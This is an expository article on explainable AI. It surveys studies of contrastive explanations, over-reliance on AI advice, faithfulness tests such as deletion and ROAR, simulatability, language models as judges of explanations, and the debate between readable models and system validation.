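A contrastive explanation gives the AI's reasons for choosing one option over another that the person is likely to have in mind. Buçinca and colleagues tested such explanations on 628 people, who chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. In one case, a retired woman who was not very active wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. According to the contrastive one, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but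 Pilates would do more for her flexibility. The researchers used a second model, trained on other people's answers, to predict what a person would choose.

Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. On the last five questions, people who had seen contrastive explanations scored 47%, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who never had an AI. These scores are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. The gain over ordinary explanations is less than half a question out of five, and the researchers measured it immediately afterward. Still, it is evidence that an explanation can teach people something they can use without the AI.

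The contrastive explanations did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. Participants accepted 58% of wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrastive explanation was even worse, so comparing the two made the AI's suggestion look good. A fairer test would sometimes offer the right answer as the alternative.

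This gain in skill came with little loss of accuracy when people had the AI's help. They were right 56% of the time, against 58% for people who saw ordinary explanations, and they felt that they had more choice. The benefit was uneven, though, as people who scored high on a test of open-mindedness got 52% of the final questions right and those who scored low got 42%.

### Making people think first

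Another approach keeps the same explanation but changes when people see it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait for the AI's help or decide for themselves before seeing it. In the maze example, such measures make it harder to accept an answer without checking it.

The prompts led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues. People did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the version that worked best. Fok and Weld add that such prompts increase mental effort and slow people down.

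Thinking first does not always keep people from accepting wrong advice. In the exercise study, one group made a choice before seeing a contrastive explanation of why the AI's suggestion was better. They accepted 59% of wrong suggestions, about the same as everyone else, and felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the explanation before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation that addresses a person's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, medical students also chose a diagnosis before they saw any advice, and many still abandoned a correct one.

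### Explanations that people choose not to see

Most experiments show everyone the explanation, but in ordinary work people can ignore it, and many do. In Chan's study of lending, participants divided a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

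Some participants skipped the explanation partly because it might reveal discrimination. When the researchers drew attention to fairness, participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those on neutral pay. When the researchers replaced the borrowers' demographic information with arbitrary details, this gap almost disappeared.

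People may also skip explanations because they lack time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians said they were too busy to review the AI's reasons for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. In terms of the maze example, time pressure makes checking so burdensome that even a good explanation isn't worth opening.

Chan's second experiment found that people also fail to recognize when an explanation would be useful. An AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional qualification. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if it showed that the gap was the reason, participants would know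 that the AI had misread the gap and could ignore the warning. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers guided them through this reasoning.

A loan officer often has information about an applicant that the model lacks, so this may be one of the most practical ways for an explanation to expose a mistake. But unlike an explanation that shows a route through a maze, this kind helps only if it is faithful. If the AI had marked the borrower down for large debts but the explanation cited the employment gap, the officer would dismiss a correct warning.

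## How can the quality of an explanation be measured?

A loan officer who overrules a model because of an explanation needs that explanation to be faithful. The officer's bank also wants to know whether explanations improve its lending, which requires a different kind of test. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests into three levels by how close they come to real use.

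Explanations can be tested at three levels. In the cheapest tests, which involve no people, a program computes a score, such as how short an explanation is or how well it identifies the features that drive the model's output. At the middle level, people do a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict what the model will do. At the top level, the explanation's intended users do their actual jobs with it, such as diagnosing patients or deciding loan applications. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend checking how much an explanation written by a human expert helps with the same work.

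Tests on the real task give the strongest evidence, but they need experts' time, and the results may take years to arrive, as when a model predicts who will repay a loan. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that language researchers rarely run them. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and found that some used artificial tasks, such as prescribing medicine to fictional aliens or counting jellybeans in a picture. People without special training can do these tasks, and researchers can control what participants know, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to real applications.

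### Deleting the important features

A common test of faithfulness deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output falls. Take a model with three inputs:

f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c

With every input at 1, the output is 0.9. To delete an input, the tester sets it to 0.

| Order of deletion | After one deletion | After two | After three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
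| a, b, c | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| c, b, a | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |

A low mean is good, because the output should fall quickly when the most important inputs are removed first. The average over all six orders is 0.30, so an explanation has to score below that to do better than guessing. The test uses only the ranking, so attributions of 5, 3 and 1 get the same score as 500, 2 and 1, although the second set would badly exaggerate the importance of input a.

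Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything the model met in training, such as an application with an income of zero or a photograph with half its pixels turned grey. The output may then fall because the input is strange, whether or not the deleted part mattered. Suppose that b and c were always equal in the training data, and that the model has picked up an extra term:

f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c − 0.5|b − c|

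The extra term is zero in every real case, so this model gives the same outputs as the first one for real cases. But deleting c now lowers the output to 0.3 instead of 0.8, and deleting b as well raises it to 0.5. The mean for the order c, b, a therefore improves from 0.43 to 0.27. Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how much of a drop comes from losing important features and how much from the noise that deletion introduces.

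In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

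### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replace the top-ranked share with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method, because it has found the pixels that carry the information. The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each combination.

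They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly as they removed features, so a useless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

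On photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal once the model was retrained, although they had looked effective without retraining. SmoothGrad did no better, despite needing 15 times as many calculations. Two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

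Retraining can also produce misleading scores. If a bank records both annual income and monthly pay, a model retrained without the income column can use monthly pay instead. Its accuracy then stays the same, so an explanation that named income gets a bad score even if the original model used only income. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend removing different amounts of the input to find the point where the last copy of the information is gone and accuracy drops sharply.

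A harder problem to get around is that the retrained network is not the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that a method can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the model.

Their proof uses two coin tosses, with the result of the first coin as the label. One model relies on the first coin and another relies on the second. A faithful method marks whichever coin the model uses. For the model that uses the second coin, the test deletes that coin, and a retrained model still predicts the label perfectly from the first. The faithful explanation therefore gets the worst possible score. A method that ignores the model and always marks the first coin gets the best possible score for both models.

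Photographs produce a similar problem. Song and colleagues deleted half the pixels from pictures of birds in two ways, both random and independent of the model. A retrained network was right 71.0% of the time when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% of the time when they formed a single rectangle, since a solid block can hide a whole wing or head. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that highlight solid patches. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a newer variant of the test, had the same bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that its own method matched GradCAM on ROAR once the researchers smoothed its maps.

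A ROAR score is therefore weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another, especially if one of them draws smoother maps.

### Stability and planted rules

A program can also measure stability, meaning whether similar cases get similar explanations. One common measure takes a case x, tries nearby cases x′ and finds the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the list of attributions for x. In the bank's model, SHAP gives income −10 points at £30,000 and −9 at £31,000, a change of one point per £1,000. If the second applicant's figure were +20, the ratio would be 30, and neither applicant would have much reason to believe the explanation.

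An explanation method can easily be stable without being faithful, though. A program that told every applicant that income had lowered their score by 10 points would get a perfect ratio of zero without running the model. And if the model has a sharp cutoff at £35,000, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly there too.

The most direct test of faithfulness uses a model whose workings the tester already knows. For f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the correct attributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a method returns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers sum to 0.9, as a complete attribution should, but they put the least important input first. Their average error is

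(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2

For more complicated models, researchers plant a rule in the training data, as in the X-rays with text tags and the combined photographs of an espresso and a baboon. They then have to check that the model learned the rule, because it may have found another way to reach the right answers, and a faithful explanation would then look wrong. A method that explains a planted rule correctly may still fail on a model whose rules nobody chose, since that model may combine its features in ways the test didn't include. Failure is still informative, because a good method should be able to describe a three-term formula correctly.

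### Can people predict what the model will do?

If an explanation has helped someone understand a model, that person should be better at predicting its outputs. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well a person can make these predictions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

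People can do well on such tests for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020) took several precautions against this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer, so in the forward test participants made predictions about different cases from the ones they had seen explained. Participants might also have learned from the example cases alone, so they made predictions after seeing the examples without explanations, and again after seeing the same examples with explanations. The model was right more than 80% of the time, so someone who knew nothing about it could have predicted its output well by guessing the truth. To prevent this, the researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them.

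The participants were 32 undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics. They predicted whether a model would label a film review positive or negative, or whether it would put a person's income above $50,000. Before seeing explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on incomes.

LIME improved predictions about incomes by 11 percentage points, give or take 9, but predictions about reviews by only one point. A method that compares each case with a similar known example improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. No other method, including a combination of four methods, clearly helped in either kind of task or test. The paper reports 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would make about one in 20 look significant, so both results need to be replicated. Because the margins of error are wide, some of the other methods may also have helped without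 the study detecting it.

One case shows how an explanation can help people predict a model's output. The model had labeled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. LIME's weights indicated that "funny" and "moment" had driven the prediction. Both words were still in the edited review, so the label would probably stay the same. Of six responses from people who saw LIME or the similar example, five were right, up from three before the explanations.

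Simulatability measures how well a person understands the model, not how useful the explanation is. A loan officer may be able to predict that the model will refuse an applicant without knowing whether the refusal is a mistake.

### Separate scores for right and wrong advice

Tests of people's decisions need to separate cases where the AI's advice is right from cases where it is wrong, as the experiments on over-reliance do. For example, if an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80, the test needs to report people's decisions in those 80 cases separately from their decisions in the other 20.

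| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

Rejecting wrong advice counts as a correct decision because, with only two options, the other one must be right. A study that reported only accuracy would show an improvement from 78 to 80 and miss that people accepted 80% of the AI's mistakes, up from 50%. They would also have scored 80 by accepting all of the AI's advice without reading it.

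These acceptance rates include cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway, which Schemmer and colleagues exclude by recording a first decision. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their two formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the right answer / cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

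relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer / cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

Suppose that, in the example above, people start out wrong in 20 of the 80 cases where the AI is right, and start out right in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. Without explanations, they switch to the AI's right answer in 8 of the 20 cases they started out wrong, and keep their own right answer in 10 of the 14. With explanations, they switch in 16 of the 20 and keep their own answer in only 4 of the 14. Relative AI reliance rises from 40% to 80%, while relative self-reliance falls from 71% to 29%.

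The same trade-off appears in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the fall anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%, so the study does little to establish the size of either effect.

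People can show low self-reliance without being careless. If nothing about a case distinguishes wrong advice from right, a person who is less accurate than the AI does best by accepting all of its advice, including its mistakes. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2024) at Northwestern University argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a sound statistical basis. It proposes separating how likely people are to follow advice from how well they can tell one situation from another.

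Signal detection theory, an older set of tools from research on how people detect faint signals, draws a similar line. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use it to study language models that check other models' work, but the formulas apply equally to people:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects, and F is the share of right advice that the same person rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. d′ measures how well the person distinguishes wrong advice from right, and c measures how much doubt the person needs before rejecting advice.

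In the worked example, H falls from 50% to 20% and F from 15% to 5%, so d′ drops from 1.04 to 0.80 and c rises from 0.52 to 1.24. The explanations made people slightly worse at judging the advice and much more willing to accept it. An employer might use warnings or incentives to correct people who accept advice too readily, but people who can't tell good advice from bad need better information.

### Why ratings mislead

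Hase and Bansal asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 7, which is much easier than testing whether the explanations help, but found no evidence that the ratings predicted how accurately participants predicted the model's output. For the income task, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Participants gave the combination of four methods the second-highest rating for that task, but it improved their predictions by only 0.3 points. The ratings were not worthless, as LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain.

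Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared useful explanations with placebic (empty) ones. They recruited people online to solve chess puzzles based on two tactics, the fork (one piece attacks two others at once) and the pin (a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one). During up to ten practice puzzles, a computer recommended a move after each mistake. One group saw only the move. Another also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third saw a useful explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

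The researchers scored each puzzle by

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so that quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Explanation during practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On puzzles that each took at least two moves, people who had seen useful explanations scored the equivalent of a perfect solution in 30 seconds, and people who had seen placebic ones scored the equivalent of a perfect solution in 48 seconds. This difference was statistically significant. But the groups' ratings of the practice, the computer and its explanations did not differ significantly, so a survey alone would have given no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

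The study's results support a narrower conclusion than its opening argument that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none. Placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied than no explanation. People who saw useful explanations did not score significantly higher on the test than people who saw none. With about 30 people in each group answering the survey, the study could also have missed real differences in satisfaction. The rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and the researchers suspect that this annoyed people.

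A fluent text can also score well on quality without helping anyone. Lukassen and colleagues worked with a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. Language models turned the SHAP values for each forecast into short written explanations. In an earlier study, explanations of this kind scored 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for quality. The new experiments tested whether the explanations helped a judge who already had the SHAP values.

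| Judge's task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how changes to the data would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate an error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognize a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

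Only the last difference was statistically significant, but the other results don't rule out real gains. In the second task, for example, the text could have more than doubled the odds of a correct answer or lowered them by a fifth. In a further experiment, some judges received an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time, compared with 47.9% for judges with the proper text and 45.0% for those with none. The proper text raised confidence slightly, from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5. The mismatched text raised it to 3.90, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

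For the last task, the researchers corrupted the record of past electricity use so that use appeared low in cold weeks and high in warm ones. A language model then wrote a reasonable-sounding account of each resulting forecast. Judges who read these accounts caught the bad forecasts only half as often, but they also approved more of the good ones. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.1 with or without the accounts, so the judges had become more lenient but not clearly worse at telling good forecasts from bad. This leniency is still a problem for anyone who uses the forecasts, because judges who read the accounts approved 85% of the bad ones.

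### Can language models judge explanations for people?

The judges in the electricity experiments were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same models that had written the explanations. Language models can make thousands of judgements in the time it takes to recruit one participant, and some evidence supports using them as judges. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a model to predict another model's outputs from explanations, and cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with how useful people found the explanations. But Lukassen and colleagues cite a study in which language models matched people's conclusions about broad qualities but were weaker at checking numbers. Their own tasks required such checks, and they accept that their results only suggest how people would behave.

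A language model may also do well on a test without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, for example whether it would take a short biography to be that of a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The classifier was wrong on half the cases, so someone who always gave the true label would score 0.5. But on several datasets, language models scored above 0.7 when they saw only the task and the names of the labels. To reach 0.7, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

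0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The language models seem to have solved the task themselves and had difficulty with the same cases as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their answers. One method described "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the average score across the three professions was 0.712 with both. Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

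An earlier version of the test tried to prevent this by replacing the label names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on. Poché and colleagues got around this with an explanation that only named the predicted class, which revealed that Class_1 meant "surgeon", for example, but nothing else about how the classifier worked. This explanation beat every real explanation method they tried. They recommend including an empty explanation like this in every such test, as well as more cases where the classifier is wrong and several language models as judges. Three of their four judges showed small gains from explanations, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. All four were fairly small models, so stronger ones may behave differently.

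People often accept more wrong answers when an AI explains itself, but explanations can make language models reject more correct ones. Chen and colleagues asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks an assistant had supposedly carried out. The models caught at least 99% of the errors however long the account was, but some rejected more correct recommendations with an account than without one. In the model with the most false rejections, the rate rose from 58% without an account to 96% with the most detailed one. The accounts hardly affected two Claude models. Labeling each review with the restaurant it described greatly reduced the false rejections but did not eliminate them.

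The errors in this experiment were easy to find because the screen always showed a review that exposed the problem. A language model might be much more likely to accept an error it could not check. The electricity judges became more lenient when they read explanations, while some of the restaurant judges became stricter, so a result from one set of artificial judges may not hold for another, let alone for people. Researchers can use language models to cheaply choose which explanations to test with people, but they would need to compare models and people on the same task before replacing people altogether.

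### Testing the tests

Measures of faithfulness often contradict each other. Guided Backprop has received very different verdicts:

| Test | Result for Guided Backprop |
|---|---|
| Randomizing the network, with ordinary photographs | Failed, while the plain gradient passed |
| Randomizing the network, with two photographs combined | Passed, as did the plain gradient |
| Blurring the top-ranked regions | Clearly better than gradient methods |
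| Deleting the top-ranked pixels and retraining | Worse than random, as was the plain gradient |

The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things. Randomization shows whether a map depends on what the network learned, blurring shows how one network reacts to damaged images, and ROAR shows how much information remains for a new network to learn from. A developer who wants to know what an existing model depends on would find a blurring test more useful than ROAR, as long as the blurred images are not too different from those the model was trained on. But someone who can choose the test could make the same method look good or bad.

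One way to check a measure is to apply it to explanations whose quality is known. Hooker and colleagues did this with the worst possible ranking, Song and colleagues with random rectangles, and Poché and colleagues with bare class names. If an explanation that contains nothing about the model gets a good score, a good score for a real method proves little. Planted rules allow the opposite check, which is whether the measure gives the correct explanation a good score. ROAR fails both checks in the example of the two coins.

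These checks still don't show whether a good score predicts better decisions at a bank or a hospital. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, recording how well each method worked on each task. Patterns in the table might show which cheap tests suit which kinds of work. They suggested, for example, a collection of loan-discrimination cases in which the explanations would have to help a lawyer. Filling in the table would be slow and expensive because every entry would need its own experiment on the real task.

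## Should unreliable explanations be tested, replaced or dropped?

Testing explanations on real work is slow and expensive, so a bank or hospital might reasonably ask whether it needs them at all. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read, which needs no separate explanation. Several researchers in medicine would keep the black box, stop explaining its individual predictions and test whether the whole system helps patients. A third option is to keep an explanation only where evidence shows that it serves a particular purpose.

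### Replace the black box

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, so a bank that can write one in readable form can use it to make decisions and stop using the black box. If the bank can't, its explanation is wrong for some applicants. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and a loan officer looking at a single application cannot tell whether the explanation is right for that person.

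The bank's scoring formula is short enough to print on the back of the refusal letter. If the bank had printed it there, the applicant who changed jobs to earn £35,000 would have seen that they would lose 12 points for years in the job by moving, and could have stayed.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age and income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin and others tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

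Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
- of any age with more than three earlier offences,

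and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar error rates of each kind.

A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

and among three it is about 3%. A typing mistake in a COMPAS form can change a bail decision, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation is unlikely to find it.

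CORELS chooses its rules by minimizing

share of past cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Lower scores are better, so three rules that are wrong 34% of the time, scoring 0.37, would beat eight rules that are wrong 32% of the time, scoring 0.40. Checking every possible list of rules could take impractically long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

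The comparison with COMPAS doesn't show, though, that three rules can match a model that really is too complex to follow. Rudin notes that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and that its documentation suggests people could understand it if its owner published it. The example is still a good reason for courts not to buy a secret score.

Other evidence supports replacing black-box models when the data is tabular. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, report that machine-learning models have not consistently beaten well-specified statistical ones at predicting patients' risks. Replacement is harder for images and language, because nobody has a list of rules that can find pneumonia in the pixels of an X-ray or answer a customer's letter. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, and hopes to build some forms of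 interpretability into them without losing accuracy, but most of such a network would still be uninterpretable.

In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, studies that included some form of explainability outlined tumours slightly better than those that didn't (0.916 against 0.891 on a measure of overlap), but the difference could easily be chance. Most of the explainable studies used heatmaps made after the model had produced its output. These heatmaps don't change the output, so they can't reduce accuracy, and the comparison doesn't show whether a readable model would be less accurate.

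Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a readable model may sometimes be worth having even if it is less accurate, because patients benefit only from what doctors do with it. In an invented example, a black box is right about 90 of 100 patients. Doctors who can't see its reasons reject 12 of its right answers and correct two of its wrong ones, so 80 patients get the right diagnosis. A readable model is right about only 86, but doctors reject four of its right answers and correct five of its wrong ones, so 87 patients get the right diagnosis. The argument works only if doctors catch more mistakes when they can read the model. It also requires that doctors don't always follow the black box, since they would then get 90 diagnoses right.

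Experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021, cast doubt on the first assumption. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that was a simple weighted sum. Some saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. People who saw a two-feature model's weights were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at. The disease-risk study by Xuan and colleagues also found that people drew false conclusions from faithful explanations of simple models.

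This undermines the hope that a loan officer will catch errors just because the formula is on the screen, but it weakens the rest of Rudin's case less. An auditor, a journalist or the applicant's lawyer can study a published formula for a week, and they will be arguing about what the model really does. The law students in the bail experiment mostly rejected the model when they saw its actual rules.

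When people can't see a model's rules, they may argue about the wrong model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a surrogate model that used race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that only the surrogate depended on race. An unfaithful explanation can therefore suggest a fault that the original model doesn't have, as well as hide a real one.

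Rudin suggests two laws. One would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model is equally accurate. The other would only require a company that sells a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The first could ruin companies that depend on selling black-box predictions, and Rudin concedes that it might reduce industry's involvement if lawmakers applied it too broadly. The second is much harder to object to. The company would need an analyst's time to comply, and people could then compare the models' accuracy on that task instead of arguing about whether accuracy and readability conflict in general.

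### Drop the explanations and validate the system

Black-box models are hardest to replace in medicine because it uses many images. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations of single predictions falsely reassure doctors and patients, and that thoroughly validating the whole system protects patients better.

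Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. The hospital keeps using the black box because it is usually the most accurate model available. The explanation is produced separately, so it may reveal little about how the black box reached its output, but the doctor still feels better informed. Babic and colleagues call this feeling "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

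Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a study in which heatmaps for X-rays were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. Some clinics already use such heatmaps to check the quality of an AI's readings. A heatmap that misses the diseased area might misrepresent which part of the image the model relied on, or it might correctly show that the model relied on a different part. A clinic that uses the heatmap for quality control needs to know which, but can't determine this from the heatmap itself.

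Validation asks whether the system works. Baydili and colleagues list what they would want before a hospital relies on a diagnostic AI:

- tests at hospitals that had no part in building it,
- tests on new patients as they arrive, without picking the convenient ones,
- separate results for different groups of patients,
- a study of how doctors work with it, and of whether patients do better, and
- monitoring after the hospital starts to use it.

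This requires much more than a high score on old data, which is all that many models have, but it doesn't require anyone to know how the model works.

Getting doctors to trust a system is a poor goal if the system may not deserve that trust. Yet the usual argument for explanations is that doctors won't trust a system without them. The brain tumour review makes this argument, and found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered included any explainability. Not all doctors ask for explanations, though. The busy clinicians wanted proof from clinical tests instead.

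A more serious objection is that validation can miss a shortcut when the test data share it with the training data. Rudin cites a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine and not anything medical. If a hospital uses its portable machine only for patients too ill to leave their beds, the word does predict illness there, and the model would score well on more X-rays from that hospital by using it. Testing at a hospital that labels its X-rays differently would probably expose this shortcut.

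Some shortcuts exist nearly everywhere. In a University of Michigan article, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed women with heart failure, so a model learns to associate being female with lower risk. Suppose the test data include 100 women and 100 men who have heart failure, but doctors diagnosed only 60 of the women and 90 of the men. A model that reproduces the doctors' records gets a perfect score but misses 40 women. Separate results for men and women don't reveal the problem, because the model scores 100% on both. Testing the model at a second hospital doesn't reveal it either if the doctors there make the same mistake.

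An explanation might help here. A developer who saw that being female lowered the predicted risk could ask whether that reflected a real medical difference or doctors' habits. But the developer would have to notice the effect and suspect it, and Adebayo and colleagues found explanations ineffective at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspected. A more reliable check would be to give everyone in the test set a heart scan and compare the model's predictions with the scans instead of the records. The example is therefore an objection to validating against bad records, which better validation would fix. However, scanning people no doctor thinks are ill is expensive, and someone has to suspect the records first.

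Grote, who writes on the philosophy of medical machine learning, argues that findings about a model's performance carry over to new settings much less reliably than findings from randomized drug trials. This is a difficulty for advocates of validation, who often compare AI with drugs, which doctors prescribe on the strength of clinical trials without always knowing how they work. A drug acts on roughly the same biology in the next town, but the scanners, record-keeping and mix of patients that affect a model's performance may be different there. Having each hospital test the system on its own patients, and keep testing it, is a sensible response, but small hospitals may not be able to afford the permanent expense.

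The five-year-old argument has also become more general. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which counts Ghassemi among its many co-authors, proposes that researchers certify how well AI systems perform instead of explaining them after the fact. Qualified experts would check outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and people would rely on a system because of its record. The paper also proposes firmer scientific foundations for the field, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical study of models that makes no claim to explain the world.

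They are less hostile to explanation than the title suggests. They object to post-hoc explanations meant to win a user's trust, but accept that the same tools are useful for debugging. They also cite a study that sorted 34 explanation systems into seven kinds. The kind that let users interact with the system and adapted in response contributed most to their understanding but was the least used, which could be a reason to build more systems of that kind.

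Validation does little for an applicant the bank has refused. If the bank proves that its model is right about 95% of applicants, that is a reason to let the bank use the model, but this applicant still doesn't know whether they are among the other 5%, whether the bank has the wrong number of missed payments on file, or what to do next. Ghassemi and colleagues wrote about patients, who mostly want the right diagnosis and have a doctor on their side. The refused applicant is in a dispute with the bank and has to be able to argue against its decision.

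### Keep the explanations that pass a test

Both positions leave some explanations in use, because Rudin does not have a readable substitute for every image model, and Afroogh and colleagues would let developers keep their tools. The people who use these explanations still need to know which ones work, and what counts as working depends on what the explanation is used for.

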